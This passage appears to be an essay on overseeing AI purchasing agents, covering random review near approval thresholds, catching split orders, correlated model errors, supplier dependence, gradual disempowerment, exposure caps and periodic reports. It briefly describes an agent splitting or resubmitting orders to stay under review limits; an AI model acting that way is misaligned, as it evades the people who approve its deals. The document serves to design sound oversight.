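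The buyer also has to notice that the order belongs to a series. If a buyer who sees one of the orders notices this 60% of the time, the chance of catching the series of twelve falls to about 52%. Showing the buyer the firm's other recent orders for the same goods would probably raise that chance.

Reviewing a flat 10% of deals below $10,000 would be expensive. The firm has about 800 of these deals a week, so it would add 80 reviews to the 200 it already does above the threshold. It could instead review 10% of the deals just under the threshold and 1% of the rest. If 50 deals a week fall between $8,000 and $10,000, that comes to 12 or 13 reviews. The reviews near the threshold almost cover their cost, because a $120 review of a $9,000 order prevents an expected loss of $108.

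The software should make the random choice after both sides settle the terms but before the deal closes, so the buyer can still refuse the deal. If the agent withdraws a chosen order and resubmits it with a small change, the new version should still go to the buyer.

### The cost to honest repeat orders

A firm that buys $9,000 of foam every month usually does so because it uses that much foam, but an aggregation rule based on totals treats these orders the same as a split purchase. Suppose the firm's 800 small deals a week average $2,000, for a total of $1.6 million, and nearly all go to regular suppliers. Even if the $25,000 cap resets after every approval, the rule would send roughly 60 more deals a week to people for review, enough work for about two more buyers.

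Those reviews are worth their cost only if buyers look at the whole series. Reviewing a single $2,000 order prevents an expected loss of $24, a fifth of what the review costs. But if the same terms apply to every order, a buyer who finds a bad price or clause also protects the next $25,000 of orders, so the review is worth about $300 on average.

Aggregation can also discourage small trial orders. If the firm wants to try a new kind of foam, counting all the orders it might eventually place as one deal would send even the first one to a buyer for approval. The rolling cap is less strict because it lets the first orders close automatically and triggers a review once the firm has some experience with the foam.

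A buyer could approve predictable purchases, such as the year's foam, in advance. The approval might be limited to this supplier, a maximum price per sheet, and spending of $9,000 a month and $108,000 in total. Orders within those limits would close automatically without counting towards the cap. At the usual rates, this single $120 review would prevent an expected loss of nearly $1,300, because it happens before the first order. The buyer could also ask for a discount on the full $108,000, which an agent placing monthly orders to stay under a limit would have no reason to request.

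## What many small automatic deals add up to, and who has agreed to them

A firm can put every deal in the right tier, catch every split order, and still lose heavily on deals that gave nobody a reason to review them. When the illustrative firm has only 64 review slots a week, its agent closes the other 936 deals automatically, and none of them comes near a threshold. If each of these deals is $200 worse than it should be, the firm loses $187,200 a week, or about $9.7 million a year.

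### Why the errors may not cancel out

Suppose the agent misses the right price by about $200 on a typical deal, as often in the firm's favour as against it. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total for 936 deals will typically be off by only about $6,100. If the errors in any two deals have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the total is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)),

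where n is the number of deals and σ is the typical error in one. With ρ at only 0.1, the total will typically be off by about $59,500. If every deal has the same error, the total is off by the full $187,200.

A model that follows the same instructions in every deal can easily repeat an error. For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine language models from three companies. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the joint gain was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. If a typical deal creates $2,000 for the two sides to share, a buyer that gets 40% instead of 50% is $200 worse off.

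Instructions can matter even more. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these settings explained 90% of the variation their design produced in each side's share. If a firm puts a poorly chosen setting of this kind in its standing rule, that setting applies to all 936 deals.

Stronger models solve only part of the problem. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. Code can catch such contracts by calculating the profit before closing, but a contract that is $200 worse than it should be will usually pass that check. Strong models can also end up with a poor share of the gain. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also reports that bargaining biases remain common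 even as models become more capable. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the price databases and approval rules that companies add, so a real purchasing system may do better.

Correcting the instruction once would save the full $187,200 a week. Reviewing the deals one by one would save nothing on net. Every deal has a $200 defect and reviewers catch 60% of defects, so each review prevents a $120 loss on average and costs $120.

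### Checking one model with another

A firm might ask a model from a different company to check its agent's contracts, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

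Taking a vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often produced a different one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three models with equally large errors reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The study used older models, and forecasting world events is quite different from reading a supply contract. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from different companies can be confident in the same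 wrong answer, but its sample was too small to be conclusive.

These studies suggest that when two models agree a clause is harmless, their agreement is weak evidence that it is. But in the bargaining experiment, different companies' models divided the gains very differently, so giving some of the deals to another company's agent could help reveal a price problem.

Similar errors can also harm suppliers. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Purchasing agents could all pass over the same good supplier until it went out of business, and no buyer would see this in its own deals. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures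 that no single organisation's controls can reach.

### Orders that the firm can cancel only one at a time

Losing suppliers can also make a group of deals irreversible, even if each deal is reversible on its own. Suppose the illustrative firm places 50 motor orders a month. In January a buyer approves the year's purchases in advance, so they don't count toward the $25,000 cap per supplier. The agent may use any of three approved suppliers, must take the lowest price, and may accept only orders that the firm can cancel for $1,000.

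In January the main supplier gets 20 of the 50 orders. It is usually slightly cheaper, so by December it gets all 50. One of the other suppliers has closed its motor line, and the remaining one has room for only ten orders a month.

The firm can still cancel any one order for $1,000 and buy the motors elsewhere. If it has to leave the main supplier altogether, it must cancel 50 orders and can replace only ten. If each missing order costs it $20,000 in lost production, the total cost is

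50 × $1,000 + 40 × $20,000 = $850,000.

A router that scores each order as if it were the only one the firm would cancel puts the total at $50,000. Each score is correct on its own, but the total is wrong because all the orders depend on the same ten replacements.

In the same way, the firm can lose its ability to negotiate. If a person needs two hours to negotiate a routine deal, replacing the agent on 936 deals a week would take about 47 full-time buyers. This matters less for deals that nobody negotiated before the firm used the agent, because the firm could go back to standard terms. The rest would require skills that its staff may have lost through lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills to become experts in it, so new staff may lack them too.

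### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI replaces that work and participation, people lose the influence that kept these institutions serving them. This can happen without a sudden AI takeover, and losing influence in one area can make losses in the others harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

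People might keep their official powers throughout. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, formal authority can remain after effective influence has gone. In December, the illustrative firm's managers still have the right to cancel their motor orders, but they can't do so without stopping production.

Competition could push firms in this direction even if their managers are uneasy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. A firm that keeps human buyers on routine deals may likewise lose business to one that doesn't.

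Critics doubt that this process would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either require AI systems that don't do what people want or end with power in the hands of a few people. People who own companies would still receive the income, and AI could invest it for them. Handing decisions to AI that reliably serves human interests might even be an improvement. The notes add that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* sees no massive gap today between what shareholders want and what companies do, although many shareholders have little idea what their companies do.

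In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance and political conflict.

One reply, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that even if everyone had an AI representative that served them faithfully, these representatives might not solve important collective problems. The motor market is a small example. Each buyer's agent can faithfully get the lowest price, and together the agents can drive out suppliers that all the buyers would want in reserve.

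For supply contracts, the critics seem right about who would keep power. The illustrative firm's shareholders would still own it and receive its profits, even if its buyers and smaller suppliers had lost their say. But the argument that people can respond in time depends on somebody noticing the change while there is still an alternative. The motor orders moved to one supplier two or three a month, and nobody was responsible for tracking the total.

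### Who agreed to depend on one supplier?

The buyer approved the rule for motors, the agent followed it, and each order was sound, but it is less clear whether anyone agreed to the orders' combined result.

One view is that whoever approves a standing rule has agreed to whatever happens under it. Agency law treats authorised acts in much the same way. Rida writes that under European law consent always comes from a person, either the user or a representative, though mistake, fraud or duress can invalidate it. None of these happened here, so the firm has to honour the orders it has placed.

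This view is fair to the supplier, which could not have known what the firm's managers had thought about. It also gives the buyer a reason to write the rule carefully. But the buyer authorised orders, and nothing in them showed that the firm would come to depend on one supplier. The firm is responsible for that dependence, although nobody there decided on it.

On a stricter view, a firm is party to a deal only if someone there understood its terms, so this firm agreed to none of the orders. The law doesn't go this far, as the American and UN rules on automated contracts show, and few suppliers would sell to a firm that could disown any contract it hadn't read. Still, something is lost when nobody knows the terms, because nobody can tell when they have stopped suiting the firm. But reading the orders would not have prevented the dependence, since a buyer could have understood each of the year's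 600 orders individually and still approved them all.

Under a middle view, people would approve the rule in advance and then, at regular intervals, approve all the deals made under it as a group. At the end of March, the managers would have seen the main supplier's share rise from 20 orders to about 28, and they could have told the agent to keep a second supplier. This approval could not have cancelled orders that were already binding, but it would have let them decide on the total while they could still change it.

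If the managers had first looked in December, their approval would have meant little, since refusing would have stopped production. The interval between approvals therefore has to be shorter than the time in which the firm could lose its alternatives. The agency view works best for settling what the firm owes its suppliers, but periodic approval is a better test of whether people at the firm have agreed to where its deals are leading.

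### Caps on exposure and dependence

The firm can put limits on totals as well as on single deals. If all 936 automatic deals in the earlier example went bad, at an average unrecovered loss of $4,000 each, the firm would lose about $3.7 million of its $5 million in capital on one week's deals. Normally only about 2% of deals have a serious defect, so the loss would be far smaller, but a bad clause in the template could affect every deal that uses it.

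An exposure cap should therefore apply to the combined possible loss from deals that could fail for the same reason, such as those that use the same template or the same version of the agent. The firm might limit a new version to $500,000 of possible unrecovered loss, or about 125 deals, until someone has checked 30 of them. If the new version causes a defect in 10% of its deals, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 has the defect.

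A dependence cap limits the share of any important item that comes from one supplier. Suppose the firm limits its main motor supplier to 30 of the 50 monthly orders and gives the other 20 to a second supplier, which keeps room for ten more. Leaving the main supplier would then cost $430,000 instead of $850,000. If the second supplier charges $100 more per order, the cap costs $24,000 a year. The cap is worth having if the chance of needing to leave the main supplier in a given year is more than about 6%. The firm probably doesn't need a cap for cardboard boxes, which many companies sell.

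### Expiry dates and periodic reports

A standing rule should also expire on a set date unless a person renews it. Otherwise it can stay in force after the conditions that made it sensible have changed, and perhaps after whoever wrote it has left the firm. The firm could make each rule last 90 days and require the person renewing it to read a report on the deals it produced. Any signed statement of the agent's authority should carry the same expiry date.

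If all the rules expired on the same day, 936 deals a week would need human approval, and the buyers have time for 64, so the firm should stagger the expiry dates. When a rule lapses, the agent should stop starting new negotiations of that kind instead of filling the reviewers' queue. The firm also has to limit the length of the contracts, because a three-year contract signed on the last day of a 90-day rule still lasts three years.

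The report should cover things that no single contract shows:

| Measure | An illustrative warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Average price compared with similar deals negotiated by people | The agent pays $200 more | Correct the instructions or try another model |
| Largest supplier's share of each important item | A rise from 40% to 56% in three months | Set a dependence cap |
| Possible unrecovered loss on deals with the same template | $3.7 million | Check the template and slow new deals |
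| Staff who have negotiated such a deal in the past year | Two people, one about to retire | Give more of these deals to people |

Each figure should appear next to its value when the firm adopted the rule. A rise of two or three motor orders a month looks harmless when compared only with the previous month, but comparing the latest figure with the starting one shows that orders have grown from 20 to 50 a month.

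### Keeping some routine deals for people

To make this comparison, the firm has to keep some people negotiating. It could give its buyers 20 routine deals a week, which would take them about 40 hours and cost $3,200 a week at $80 an hour. After 13 weeks it would have 260 deals to compare with the agent's. If the prices of similar deals vary by about $1,000 for ordinary reasons, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than $125 between the two averages. The firm could therefore notice a $200 gap that it couldn't see in any one contract.

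The same deals would help the buyers keep their skills. Twenty deals a week would not prepare the firm to replace its agent overnight, but the buyers would still know the suppliers and current prices, and could train others. The firm should choose the deals at random. If it gave the buyers only deals the agent had failed to close, they would get little practice with ordinary ones, and the agent's prices would look better than they were when compared with theirs.
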